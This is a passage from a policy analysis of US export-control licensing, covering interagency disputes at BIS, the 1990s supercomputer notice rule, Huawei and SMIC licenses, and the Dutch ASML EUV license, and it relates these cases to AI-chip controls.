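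The political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player in *Veto Players* (2002) as someone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, and argues that change becomes harder as veto players grow more numerous and want more different things. Tsebelis was writing about governments and legislatures, but the idea fits licensing well. When an export needs a license, the status quo is that the goods stay in the country. Under the voting rules, no reviewing agency is a veto player, since Defense can lose every vote and the license can still be issued. But officials must also register the application, refer it, hold a meeting, record a decision and send the license out. Whoever is responsible for one of these steps can preserve the status quo by not taking it.

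The order removes this power from the reviewing agencies by treating an agency that does not respond as having no objection. It leaves the power with the president and with BIS, which controls most of the other steps. Critics of the Iraq sales had complained that Commerce approved too much, and the order gave other departments a way to object but no comparable way to make Commerce act.

An application can wait a long time because someone is using a veto or because too few people are available to work on it, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

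### How often agencies disagree

Kim's figure, that about 1% of applications go to the Operating Committee, roughly matches the official counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report* gives 446 cases out of 40,765 applications, or 1.1%. A year later the committee reviewed 614 cases out of 37,943 applications, or 1.6%. Disputes thus rose by 38% while applications fell.

Kim also writes that agencies appeal 5% to 10% of the committee's decisions and that cases rarely reach the Review Board. The official figures fit this too, as agencies took 33 cases to the Advisory Committee in fiscal 2022 and 45 in fiscal 2023, about 7% of the committee's decisions in each year. The chair, a civil servant, therefore makes the final decision in more than nine out of ten disputes.

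These percentages are a poor guide to disputes over chips. About a third of the applications in fiscal 2023 were for less sensitive military items formerly on the State Department's list, and BIS denied only 42 of those 12,328 applications. Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom bought the most of these goods by value. Disputes over advanced technology for China must be much more common than 1.6%, but BIS reports only the total. The fiscal year also ended in September 2023, before the many chip disputes that Albanese described.

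Disputes are nonetheless frequent compared with denials. In fiscal 2023, the committee reviewed 614 applications, while BIS denied 580 and returned 4,998 without action. Some of the 614 must have been approved or returned, because BIS denied fewer applications than that in total and can also deny applications on which the agencies agree.

Kim says that most decisions followed unanimous recommendations, even though the disputes committee hears only cases on which agencies disagree. This could happen if some agencies object before they know enough about the sale and change their minds when they learn more. *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs* summarizes a House committee's finding that decisions without consensus rose by 60% over fiscal 2017 to 2019, which the House committee used to argue for majority votes. Kim's statement and this finding can both be true if decisions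 without consensus were rare to begin with.

### Recommending denial to obtain information

According to GAO's June 2025 study, officials from the reviewing agencies said they had at times recommended denial in order to start the dispute procedure, because BIS would then share more information.

The cause is partly technical. BIS processes applications in its own unclassified system and sends them to the other agencies through Defense's classified system. It keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a separate classified site that only a limited number of Defense and Energy staff can access. Energy officials said they do not always know that such a report exists. Once the agencies disagree, BIS circulates the relevant material by classified email before the meeting.

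The deadlines add to the problem because an agency can pause them to get information from the applicant, but not to get information from BIS's own files. An official who still lacks BIS's report on the buyer as the 30th day approaches can recommend approval without it, or say nothing, which has much the same effect. Recommending denial keeps the question open, but the official must cite a legal basis and so has to write a case against a sale that may turn out to be harmless.

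The officials acknowledged that this can waste resources and lengthen reviews. GAO does not say how often they did it, so BIS's count of disputes may overstate how often the agencies disagree. BIS accepted that no single system holds everything the agencies need, and Commerce agreed to GAO's recommendation to give them access to all relevant information.

### Conditions removed after an agreement

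Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses for buyers in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. These licenses show a weakness in the procedure after the Operating Committee has settled a case.

BIS defended the removals by citing a memorandum on standard license wording that it had sent to the agencies in November 2014. It told GAO that conditions on five of the licenses did not comply with the memorandum, and that it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. Defense officials replied that the leaders of both agencies agreed the memorandum did not allow BIS to remove conditions on its own. They also doubted that the reviewing agencies had ever accepted the memorandum's instructions.

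BIS's argument is reasonable for two of the five licenses, whose conditions concerned items or uses outside the application, which the license would not have covered anyway. It is weaker for the other three, whose conditions repeated the exporters' assurances. An exporter must tell the other parties to a sale about the license conditions that apply to them, but may not have to pass on an assurance that appears only in its application. Repeating an assurance as a condition could therefore still matter to the buyer.

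The order gives an agency little protection against such a change. The agency has five days from the chair's decision to appeal, and BIS does not have to show it the license before issuing it. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing conditions that did not comply with the memorandum and to send such disagreements through the dispute procedure instead. GAO doubted this would be enough, because BIS had removed the conditions on the seven licenses after that procedure was over.

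## High-performance computers in the 1990s: giving every agency ten days to object

In October 1995, President Clinton announced looser export controls on high-performance computers, which can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. Two months later, he signed Executive Order 12981, which gave agencies a say in license applications. But under the looser controls, many computer sales no longer needed a license, so the agencies had no application to dispute. After American computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress gave five agencies ten days to object to a proposed sale. If any of them objected, the exporter had to apply for a license.

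### Speed thresholds and country tiers

The government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of how fast a machine could calculate in principle, not how fast it ran a particular program. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service study (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), gives the license threshold as 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994.

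From January 1996 the licensing threshold depended on the destination. Exporters needed no license for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. For tier 2, which included Latin America and much of Asia and Africa, they needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS. They could sell almost nothing to tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq. The disputes concerned tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. There the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, but 2,000 for buyers involved in military work or weapons of mass destruction.

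For a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the exporter had to decide whether the buyer was civilian, and if it decided so, it could ship at once. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) notes that in China this decision could depend on information that only the US government had. Commerce approved 395 computer licenses in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies sent 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licenses.

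The government relied heavily on a 1995 Stanford University study, commissioned by Commerce and Defense, to set the new thresholds. Its researchers concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available and impossible to control by 1997. GAO found no data or analysis to support that conclusion. The researchers were also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with such computers, but they did not, and their lead author said the government had too little information. Defense did not assess the threat either, and a former official said nobody had asked it to.

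### Sales to weapons laboratories

In 1996 Silicon Graphics, a California company, shipped four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, without asking for an export license. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood that the buyer wanted them for environmental research. The company later pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced. It also agreed to a $182,000 civil penalty, which also covered some violations involving other countries. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, the White House had refused Hewlett-Packard and IBM licenses to sell similar computers to the same laboratory at almost the same time.

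According to the Justice Department's account in *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (USIS Washington File, 1998), IBM's Russian subsidiary knew that the Arzamas-16 laboratory did research on nuclear explosives. In February 1996 IBM applied for a license to sell the laboratory one computer. Germany, from which IBM planned to ship it, refused permission in May. Around the same time, the subsidiary began negotiating with a Russian company, Ofort. In September it sold Ofort 16 other computers for about $1.5 million, knowing that they were for Arzamas-16. Those computers arrived in early October. In mid-October, eight months after IBM had applied, the Commerce Department said it would not grant the license at that time.

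The subsidiary then sold Ofort a seventeenth computer for about $600,000, and it left the Netherlands for the laboratory in February 1997. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum penalties, a criminal fine of $8.5 million and a civil fine of $171,000, which together were about four times the value of the sales. The United States at first wanted the 16 computers back, but agreed in 1999 that Russia would instead move them to a civilian computing center in the same city.

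In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems reportedly sold a computer without a license to an institute in Changsha where the Chinese military researched weapons. The computer was back in the United States by the end of November. Silicon Graphics had also sold a computer without a license to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which helps develop long-range missiles, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*.

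These cases do not all support the same remedy. If Silicon Graphics' account of the Russian sale is true, the company lacked information that a government review could have provided. IBM's subsidiary already had such information about its own sale, and a company willing to ship without a required license might also have failed to file a required notice.

### How one objection could force a license application

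Congress set the rule in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998 (text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack), which became law on November 18, 1997. Anyone who wanted to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify Commerce, which had 24 hours to pass the notice to Defense, Energy, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Commerce or any of these agencies could object in writing within ten days, in which case the exporter needed a license. Otherwise, the sale could go ahead. Exporters who knew they had a military buyer still had to apply for a license directly.

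Under the 1998 rule, an agency's objection meant that the sale needed a license. The agencies did not vote on the objection, and nobody could overrule it. The license application then went through the usual review under Executive Order 12981, in which Commerce refers the application to the agencies for advice. The objecting agency could still lose at that stage, because the chair of the Operating Committee can overrule an objection to an application.

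If no agency objected within ten days of a notice, the exporter could ship the computer, whereas goods that need a license stay in the United States until officials act on the application. Agencies that wanted to stop a sale therefore had to act quickly. The Act, as later amended, required the Defense Department to arrange its procedures so that it could object in time, but also required an official at the assistant-secretary level to make the objection.

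The Act did not limit the grounds for objecting. In guidance, the National Security Council told agencies to state whether the computer might be used for military or weapons work. State nevertheless objected on human rights grounds to two sales to Chinese public security bodies, and Commerce disputed its right to do so.

### The first thirteen months

Commerce reviewed 938 notices between February 3, 1998, when the rule took effect, and March 19, 1999, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999). That is about 16 a week, whereas the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* had predicted two, based on a Commerce official's figures for earlier exports. The agencies let 828 sales proceed and objected to 101, or 11%. The other nine notices were incomplete.

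The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 59 sales, Defense to 55, State to 14 and Commerce to three. Energy never objected. Some sales drew more than one objection, but agencies often stayed silent once another had objected, so these figures probably understate their concerns. Twenty-nine of the arms control agency's objections concerned Chinese telecommunications buyers, which it believed had close ties to the military. The agency lost its right to object when it merged into the State Department in March 1999.

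Commerce approved 16 of the 101 license applications that followed, all with conditions, and denied six. It returned the other 79 without action. Some exporters had missed a 30-day deadline for providing more information. Others withdrew because the customer had canceled, or because they could supply a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead. A licensing officer told GAO that exporters resubmitted very few of the returned applications. So most objections in effect blocked the sale without a denial, though some buyers still got a slower computer.

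Commerce approved 36% of applications from exporters who applied directly (53 of 146), compared with 16% after an objection. The two groups are not closely comparable, because direct applications also covered faster computers. Companies that had hoped to ship within ten days may have been less prepared for a license review, or less willing to wait for one.

The 503 notices for exports to China drew 59 objections. The 39 notices for India drew 21, mainly because of sanctions after its nuclear tests in May 1998. The 94 notices for Russia, whose laboratories had prompted the rule, drew three.

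Nine objections concerned buyers that had earlier received American computers without a license. GAO took this as a sign that the rule was identifying suspect buyers. Commerce replied that the nine represented only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO's evidence is also weaker because four of the nine objections involved Indian buyers and were based on the sanctions, not on what the buyers had done with the earlier computers.

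At a hearing in October 1999, Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, who had recommended the ten-day rule to Congress, said it had "performed brilliantly". His example was Digital Equipment's attempt to sell a computer to the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, which ran reactors that produced plutonium (House Armed Services Committee, *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports*, 2000). Agencies objected, and the government denied the license.

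The Act also required Commerce to inspect every computer above the threshold after its delivery to a tier 3 country. This requirement worked less well. Commerce completed checks on 104 of the 390 computers exported in the first year, including only one of the 191 in China. China allowed no such checks before June 1998, and afterward only under conditions that many of the sales did not meet. Inspectors could usually confirm a computer's location, but scientists at Energy's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide how a computer was being used.

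### Raising the threshold until no notices were left

The president could raise the threshold for notices after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days, or 60 days from October 2000. He could raise the threshold for licenses without that wait. This table gives both thresholds for civilian buyers in tier 3, based on figures from GAO and from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Change announced | License needed above (MTOPS) | Notice needed above (MTOPS) |
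|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000, from February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Notices had ended |

The rule mattered only for computers between the two thresholds, since faster ones needed a license anyway. Once the two thresholds were equal, exporters had nothing left to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* gives March 20, 2001 as the date when notices ended, three years after they began. Congress had not repealed the rule, although Clinton had recommended it, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal.

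For each increase, the president's report had to cover whether comparable computers were available from other countries, all potential military uses at the new speed, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), the August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new threshold. Officials had drawn on three of the ten categories in an existing study and said they lacked the resources to do a study of their own.

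The government justified the 2002 increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be common. The trade publication IT World Canada reported that GAO found this had not happened, and that only one of ten companies surveyed had such a machine. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure and threshold. GAO calculated in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that 28 of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a license.

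Defense replied that computing and its military uses were changing too fast for anyone to list every use. That may be true, but GAO found no mention of this difficulty in the president's report, and no indication that the administration had asked Congress to change the requirement. Under the Act, a higher threshold took effect after the waiting period whether or not the report was adequate.

### Whether anyone could control the computers

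The computer industry argued that the controls cost American companies sales without denying anyone computing power. Ordinary computers were catching up with the thresholds. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, several times the speed that required a notice in 1998. Companies also said they needed export revenue to pay for research and foreign competitors would take any orders they lost.

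GAO's 1998 study gives little support to the point about competitors. Two of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. China, India and Russia could build only small numbers of less powerful machines. Commerce replied that foreign supply was an outdated test because American computers were sold too widely for anyone to track. That is a separate claim, since wide sales make American controls harder to enforce, while foreign supply would make them pointless. How much harder depends on cost, which the Stanford researchers had not tried to calculate.

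The industry's best argument was that a buyer could link many small computers, none of which needed a license, into a powerful cluster. By early 2000 government scientists had confirmed that clusters of off-the-shelf parts could reach about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold Clinton set that August. Los Alamos scientists said people in China and India knew how to build them. They also said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to do much of the work by hand.

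GAO agreed that clusters made the existing controls ineffective, but concluded that the government should look for better ones. Milhollin argued that the industry had not shown that the 1998 rule was a burden, and predicted that raising the notice threshold to 6,500 MTOPS would send at least 100 American computers to military or weapons sites. A 1998 Energy Department study found that India and Pakistan might now make better use of slower computers, of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, in their nuclear programs because they had new test data.

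### What carries over to AI chips

A fixed speed limit for AI chips will also become outdated as chips improve, and officials will again have to decide whether to raise it because the technology has spread or because the military risk has fallen. GAO criticized MTOPS for ignoring how fast a computer retrieves data from memory. The January 2026 ceilings partly address this by limiting memory bandwidth as well as processing power. But a buyer can still build a powerful cluster by linking many chips that each fall below the limit. The November 2026 rule comes closer to solving this problem by counting the total computing power that a data center supplies to certain customers.

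The industry's argument about ordinary computers is weaker for AI chips. In 2000 a buyer could build a powerful cluster from the processors in office computers, which manufacturers expected to produce by the tens of thousands each month. A buyer cannot as easily replace a specialized chip like the H200 with ordinary retail parts. But if foreign companies sold equivalent chips in large numbers, the case for American controls would weaken in a way it did not in 1998.

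A right to object within ten days would let Defense or State challenge a chip sale that does not otherwise need a license, even if Commerce favored it. An agency's failure to object would be more dangerous than it was in 1998, because one order of chips can equip a whole data center. The right would not speed up a license application after an objection, because the application would go back into the ordinary procedure, where it could be delayed.

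Remote use would be harder to cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's computer guidance already required license applicants to say who would have remote access, where those users were and how much of the computer they could use. A notice of a chip sale could include the same information, but a data center can take on new customers after the ten days are over.

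## Huawei and SMIC, 2019 to 2025: licenses for companies on the Entity List

BIS added Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, to the Entity List in May 2019. In December 2020 it added SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licenses worth almost $103 billion for the two companies' suppliers. The written policy for both companies allowed BIS to approve less advanced goods, so it could approve many of these sales without overriding the agencies responsible for security. Critics in Congress and a former Defense official nevertheless accused Commerce of overriding those agencies.

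### What the listings required

BIS listed Huawei, citing "reasonable cause to believe" that the company had acted against American security or foreign policy interests, according to a letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023). After the listing, exporters generally needed a license to send Huawei anything the Export Administration Regulations cover, including ordinary goods not on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of sensitive items.

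In August 2020 BIS also began to require licenses for foreign-made goods destined for Huawei if the manufacturer had used American software or production tools. Earlier rules of this kind covered only products that the government considered a security risk, according to *Out of Control*, an article in a University of Chicago law journal. The new rule covered ordinary goods too. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee at the time, writes in the Bass, Berry & Sims article that it made tens of billions of dollars' worth of them subject to licensing.

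Companies disagreed about what they could still sell without a license. The Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) give an example in a review of BIS, first released in December 2023 by the committee's chairman, Michael McCaul. In September 2020 the hard drive maker Seagate said it did not believe it needed a license and kept selling to Huawei, while its competitor Western Digital stopped. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million, payable over five years, for more than $1 billion in illegal sales.

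### A strict list with written exceptions

Exporters who did apply had a fair chance of approval. Under a policy from President Trump's first term, officials presumed denial for Huawei only if an item could support 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks. For SMIC, the presumption originally covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at or below 10 nanometers (smaller numbers mean a more advanced manufacturing process). In February 2023 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told the committee that the Entity List was "not a blanket embargo". He said Huawei could receive goods "below 5G, below cloud level", according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

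The word "uniquely" mattered because a machine that could make both older and newer chips fell outside the presumption. By the time of McCaul's review, SMIC was producing 7-nanometer chips. The committee's staff thought this had almost certainly required American technology and should count as a violation. That may be right, but the chips do not show whether SMIC used equipment that BIS had licensed, that had never needed a license, or that SMIC had obtained illegally.

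BIS could also do little to check whether buyers used less advanced goods as they had promised. From 2016 to 2021, American officials made an average of 55 checks a year in China, where about 4,000 licenses were active, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's staff. Under an agreement with Beijing, they had to request a check within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years in most other countries.

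BIS may have thought a license requirement worthwhile even where it expected to approve most sales, because the requirement lets officials see each sale and attach conditions. The Congressional Research Service told the committee's staff in a briefing that BIS views the license requirement itself as the control.

The exceptions also caused disputes. For example, a component for 4G equipment might also work in 5G equipment, and agencies could disagree about whether the presumption applied. Because of such gray areas, what Kim calls a "massive number" of cases went to the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. Some of their decisions set precedents, while others applied only to the case at hand. In October 2021, four months after leaving the post, Kim still found it very difficult to predict the outcome of many of these applications.

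### Licenses worth $103 billion

The committee released its first licensing figures in October 2021. They cover November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021, the last ten weeks of Trump's first term and the first three months of President Biden's. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021) lists 113 licenses worth more than $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth more than $41 billion for SMIC's. The combined value was almost $103 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*.

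BIS received 169 applications for Huawei, according to Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, and approved about two-thirds of them. Freifeld and Alper's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* reports that BIS approved more than nine in ten applications for SMIC. In the first quarter of 2022, BIS approved another 192 licenses, worth over $23 billion, for Chinese companies on the Entity List and denied only 8% of applications, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*.

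BIS objected that the 2021 figures were "an arbitrary snapshot in time" and could "mislead industry" (Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021)). A bigger problem is that a license sets the maximum a company may ship, which can be far more than it does ship. Exporters have reason to ask for more than they expect to sell, and two competitors can each get a license for an order that only one of them will win. Most of the value Commerce licensed for export to Iraq in the 1980s was for trucks that never left the United States.

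In 2021, BIS approved licenses worth $222 billion for Chinese companies on the Entity List. All American exports to China came to only about $150 billion, judging by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's statement that licensed exports of controlled goods were worth $1.5 billion, or around 1% of the total. Chinese companies therefore cannot have received anything close to $222 billion worth of goods from the United States under these licenses. The comparison is imperfect because sales to Huawei of goods made outside the United States could need an American license without counting as American exports.

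### Why approval rates mislead

Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for licensing, told Congress that exporters generally do not file applications they expect BIS to refuse. If the licensing policy for a listed company allows case-by-case review for some goods and presumes denial for others, suppliers will apply mainly to export the first group (Kendler (2023), in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

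Suppose Huawei's suppliers want to make 1,000 sales, of which 800 involve 5G goods. They apply for licenses only for the other 200, and BIS approves 140. The approval rate is 70%, although the policy has stopped 86% of the sales.

Stephen Coonen, who reviewed exports to China for the Defense Department and resigned in protest, rejects this defense. In *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies* (2023), Coonen agrees that nobody applies for a license that is sure to be denied, but argues that companies constantly test the limit. Exporters told Defense officials that "if we shouldn't export it, the USG can deny it". According to Coonen, they apply each time for something slightly more capable, and one approval becomes the precedent for the next. Kim's remark that some Huawei and SMIC decisions set precedents gives this some support.

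Both descriptions of exporters could be accurate. A high approval rate is to be expected under both a strict policy that exporters understand and a lax one that they exploit, so it cannot show which BIS had.

The approval rate also depends on which applications are counted. Coonen puts the rate for militarily useful technology for China at over 91%, whereas Kendler says that BIS denied or returned about 26% of the 5,064 China applications it reviewed in 2022. Coonen's figure may cover a narrower group of goods or leave out returned applications. If returned applications are included, BIS approved only about 40% of applications by value for Chinese companies on the Entity List in 2021.

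### Whether Commerce overrode other agencies

McCaul also complained that BIS "routinely ignores key input" from the security and foreign policy agencies (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*, 2023). Coonen likewise testified that BIS removes Defense's conditions from licenses "with no push back from DoD leaders". GAO later found seven licenses from which BIS had removed agreed conditions, which supports Coonen's account of the practice but does not show how common it was.

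The most useful public evidence is a set of counts that BIS gave the committee for fiscal 2017 to 2019.

| | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications sent to the Operating Committee | 336 | 326 | 380 |
| Decisions without consensus | 112 | 121 | 179 |
| Approvals without consensus | 66 | 66 | 123 |
| Denials without consensus | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| Decisions that did not follow the agencies' majority | 18 | 19 | 23 |
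| Appeals to the Advisory Committee | 17 | 26 | 18 |

These counts are hard to reconcile with Kim's statement that the "vast majority" of the chair's decisions in recent years followed unanimous recommendations. Decisions without consensus equaled a third of the committee's cases in fiscal 2017 and 47% in fiscal 2019. Kim may have meant 2020 and 2021, which the counts do not cover, but unanimity would be surprising in those years because, by Kim's own account, unclear rules sent so many Huawei and SMIC cases into dispute.

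The House Foreign Affairs Committee's staff overstate their case too. They write that "more than 10 percent of the time" the chair apparently took a position that only one agency supported, and they suspect Commerce of abusing its role as both chair and member. Over the three years, the chair departed from the majority in 60 cases, which is 15% of the decisions without consensus but only about 6% of all applications sent to the chair's committee. The staff also do not say how many of the 60 were approvals, or which agencies the chair overruled.

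The rise in disputed approvals is better evidence for the critics. The chair made 58 more decisions without consensus in fiscal 2019 than in fiscal 2018, and approvals accounted for 57 of those 58.

In three years there were 412 decisions without consensus, but agencies appealed only 61 times. If three agencies opposed the chair, they could have won on appeal. The committee's staff blame the five-day deadline and the extensive paperwork, which leave agencies too little time to analyze a complicated sale. Coonen puts more of the blame on the Defense Department. A biographical note in Coonen's *U.S. Technologies and the Emboldening of China* attributes Coonen's resignation to the department's "repeated failures to defend U.S. national security priorities". If so, part of the problem was that the department's leaders did not support their own staff, and changing the Operating Committee's rules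 would not necessarily fix that.

Defense did not always want the stricter outcome. In one case that the committee's staff describe, an exporter wanted to send controlled technology to a listed company involved in the repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued for approval because the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing. State had concerns, but BIS granted the license despite the presumption of denial.

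### Commerce's answer and the missing records

Five days after McCaul released the review, Kendler told Congress that BIS examines every application for China together with Defense, Energy and State. Applications for China took about 90 days on average in 2022, compared with 43 for other countries. This joint review differs from the Iraq cases, in which Commerce often did not consult the other agencies at all, but it does not rebut the charge that BIS consulted them and then overruled them.

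Kim addresses that charge. According to the Bass, Berry & Sims article, officials had long held that an agency that disliked a policy should try to change the regulations, not ask the chair to depart from them in a single case. That standard is fair when the regulations are clear. Kim says they were unclear for Huawei and SMIC, so it is harder to claim that Defense's objections in those cases simply failed a legal test. Kim gives the task of resolving unclear policy to the Advisory Committee, which votes, so many of these disputes belonged there.

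The counts for fiscal 2017 to 2019 end in September 2019, four months after Huawei's listing and more than a year before SMIC's, so they cannot settle whether Coonen and McCaul are right. Judging the licenses that McCaul criticized would require each agency's recommendation on each application, the chair's decision and reasons, and the result of any appeal. The written policy explains the licenses if Defense recommended approval in most cases, but Coonen and McCaul are largely right if BIS approved many of them over Defense's objection.

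The committee has published totals for these companies, but not the agencies' recommendations. The 2018 law entitles the chair and the senior minority member of a responsible committee to licensing information. In November 2020, McCaul asked for all decisions on listed Chinese companies. BIS provided data on Huawei and SMIC in May 2021 but did not send the next installment until January 31, 2023.

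Competitors lack this information too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's staff mention speculation that only Qualcomm had a license to sell 4G chips to Huawei. They could neither confirm this nor rule it out from public records.

### From a reported halt to revocation

At the end of January 2023, Reuters reported that the United States had stopped granting new licenses for Huawei. A month later, Estevez told the committee that the policy was still "under assessment". In a letter of March 6, McCaul asked whether the halt was real, when it had begun, and whether BIS would revoke existing licenses. The last question mattered because only companies waiting for a new license had to stop shipping while officials considered the policy, and those that already had one could continue.

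Estevez said that a published rule, the October 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment, had already ruled out many of the sales to SMIC that BIS had previously licensed.

In May 2024 Commerce revoked some licenses for sales to Huawei, including Intel's and Qualcomm's. Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Wants to Revoke Export Licenses for Huawei, SMIC* (2024) reports that House appropriators asked BIS that summer to rescind every license to sell to Huawei, SMIC or their subsidiaries. They were concerned that companies could still sell semiconductors to Huawei for consumer devices.

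The second Trump administration says it has almost ended licensing for companies on the Entity List. According to the fiscal 2025 report by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), over 2,100 such licenses were granted under Biden, most for SMIC and Huawei. This averages about 44 a month. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16, or fewer than two a month, for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

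The fall is too large to be an accident of timing, but BIS chose the comparison to support its charge that the Biden administration had been "rubber-stamping" applications. The comparison leaves out the first quarter of 2025 and the licenses granted under Trump's first administration, which wrote the Huawei policy. BIS also doesn't say how many applications there were in those nine months, so the 16 licenses could reflect many refusals, many undecided applications, or suppliers who had stopped applying.

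## The Dutch license for ASML's most advanced machine: refusal by not deciding

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML, a maker of chip-production machines, to sell its most advanced model to a customer in China. The license expired in June 2019, before ASML had shipped the machine. ASML applied for a new license, and the government neither granted it nor announced a refusal. This stopped the sale without any formal decision, whereas an American agency that wants to stop a sale has to object and may lose.

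The machine uses lasers to generate extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and mirrors to focus it, printing the extremely narrow circuits of the fastest processors on silicon. Only ASML makes it, and the company spent around €10 billion on development, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020). ASML's *Annual Report 2025* describes an exclusive arrangement with Carl Zeiss SMT, its sole supplier of the mirrors and other optics.

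### From a license to an open application, 2018 to 2020

Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, gives the fullest account. ASML never named its customer, but press reports identified it as SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that BIS later put on the Entity List. After the Dutch government granted the license, American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The United States could require its own license for many foreign-made goods going to China if American parts made up more than 25% of their value. The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sigrid Kaag, explained in a set of parliamentary questions and answers, *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma* (Weverling, Wiersma and Kaag 2020), that only parts under American export control count toward the 25%. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, according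 to one of Reuters' sources, found that it was below the threshold.

The Americans therefore had to persuade the Dutch. Defense Department officials met Dutch officials at the Netherlands embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019. During a visit in early June, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. The license expired on June 30. On July 18, Rutte visited the White House, where he received an intelligence report on what China could do with ASML's technology.

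Reuters writes that the Dutch government "decided not to renew" the license shortly after that visit, but the public evidence is less definite. The foreign ministry's license database showed only that the old license had expired unused and that no new one followed in the next eight weeks, the usual time for considering a renewal. According to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports*, ASML said in November 2019 that it could not ship while the government was still processing its request. In January 2020 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, was surprised to have waited so long.

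That autumn a parliamentary committee asked Kaag about the application. Kaag replied on October 27 in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2020) that the cabinet never gives information about pending applications, but would make a one-time exception for this one because of its special importance. Kaag put the information in a confidential annex that only members of parliament could read. So almost 16 months after the license expired, the minister still treated the application as pending. The government may have decided in the summer of 2019, as Reuters' sources believed, but it did not publish a refusal.

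The pressure is well documented. The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, said publicly that ASML's technology "doesn't belong in certain places", according to BloombergQuint's *ASML Stays Positive Despite Being Caught by U.S., China Rift*. The evidence that this pressure caused the delay is the timing and the accounts of unnamed sources. The inference is still strong, because the same Dutch government had approved the sale a year earlier.

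Michael McCaul, the Republican who criticized BIS over Huawei, gives a different account in his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). He says the first Trump administration secured an "ironclad" signed agreement from the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep their most advanced lithography machines out of China. If so, the Dutch may have left the application open because of a secret commitment. McCaul says he took part in the talks, but he gives no date for the agreement. He also names Tokyo Electron as the Japanese maker of lithography machines, whereas ASML's *Annual Report 2020* names Canon and Nikon as its main competitors in older types of these machines. His account is evidence that the Dutch gave some assurance, but not of what they promised.

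### How the Dutch government decides

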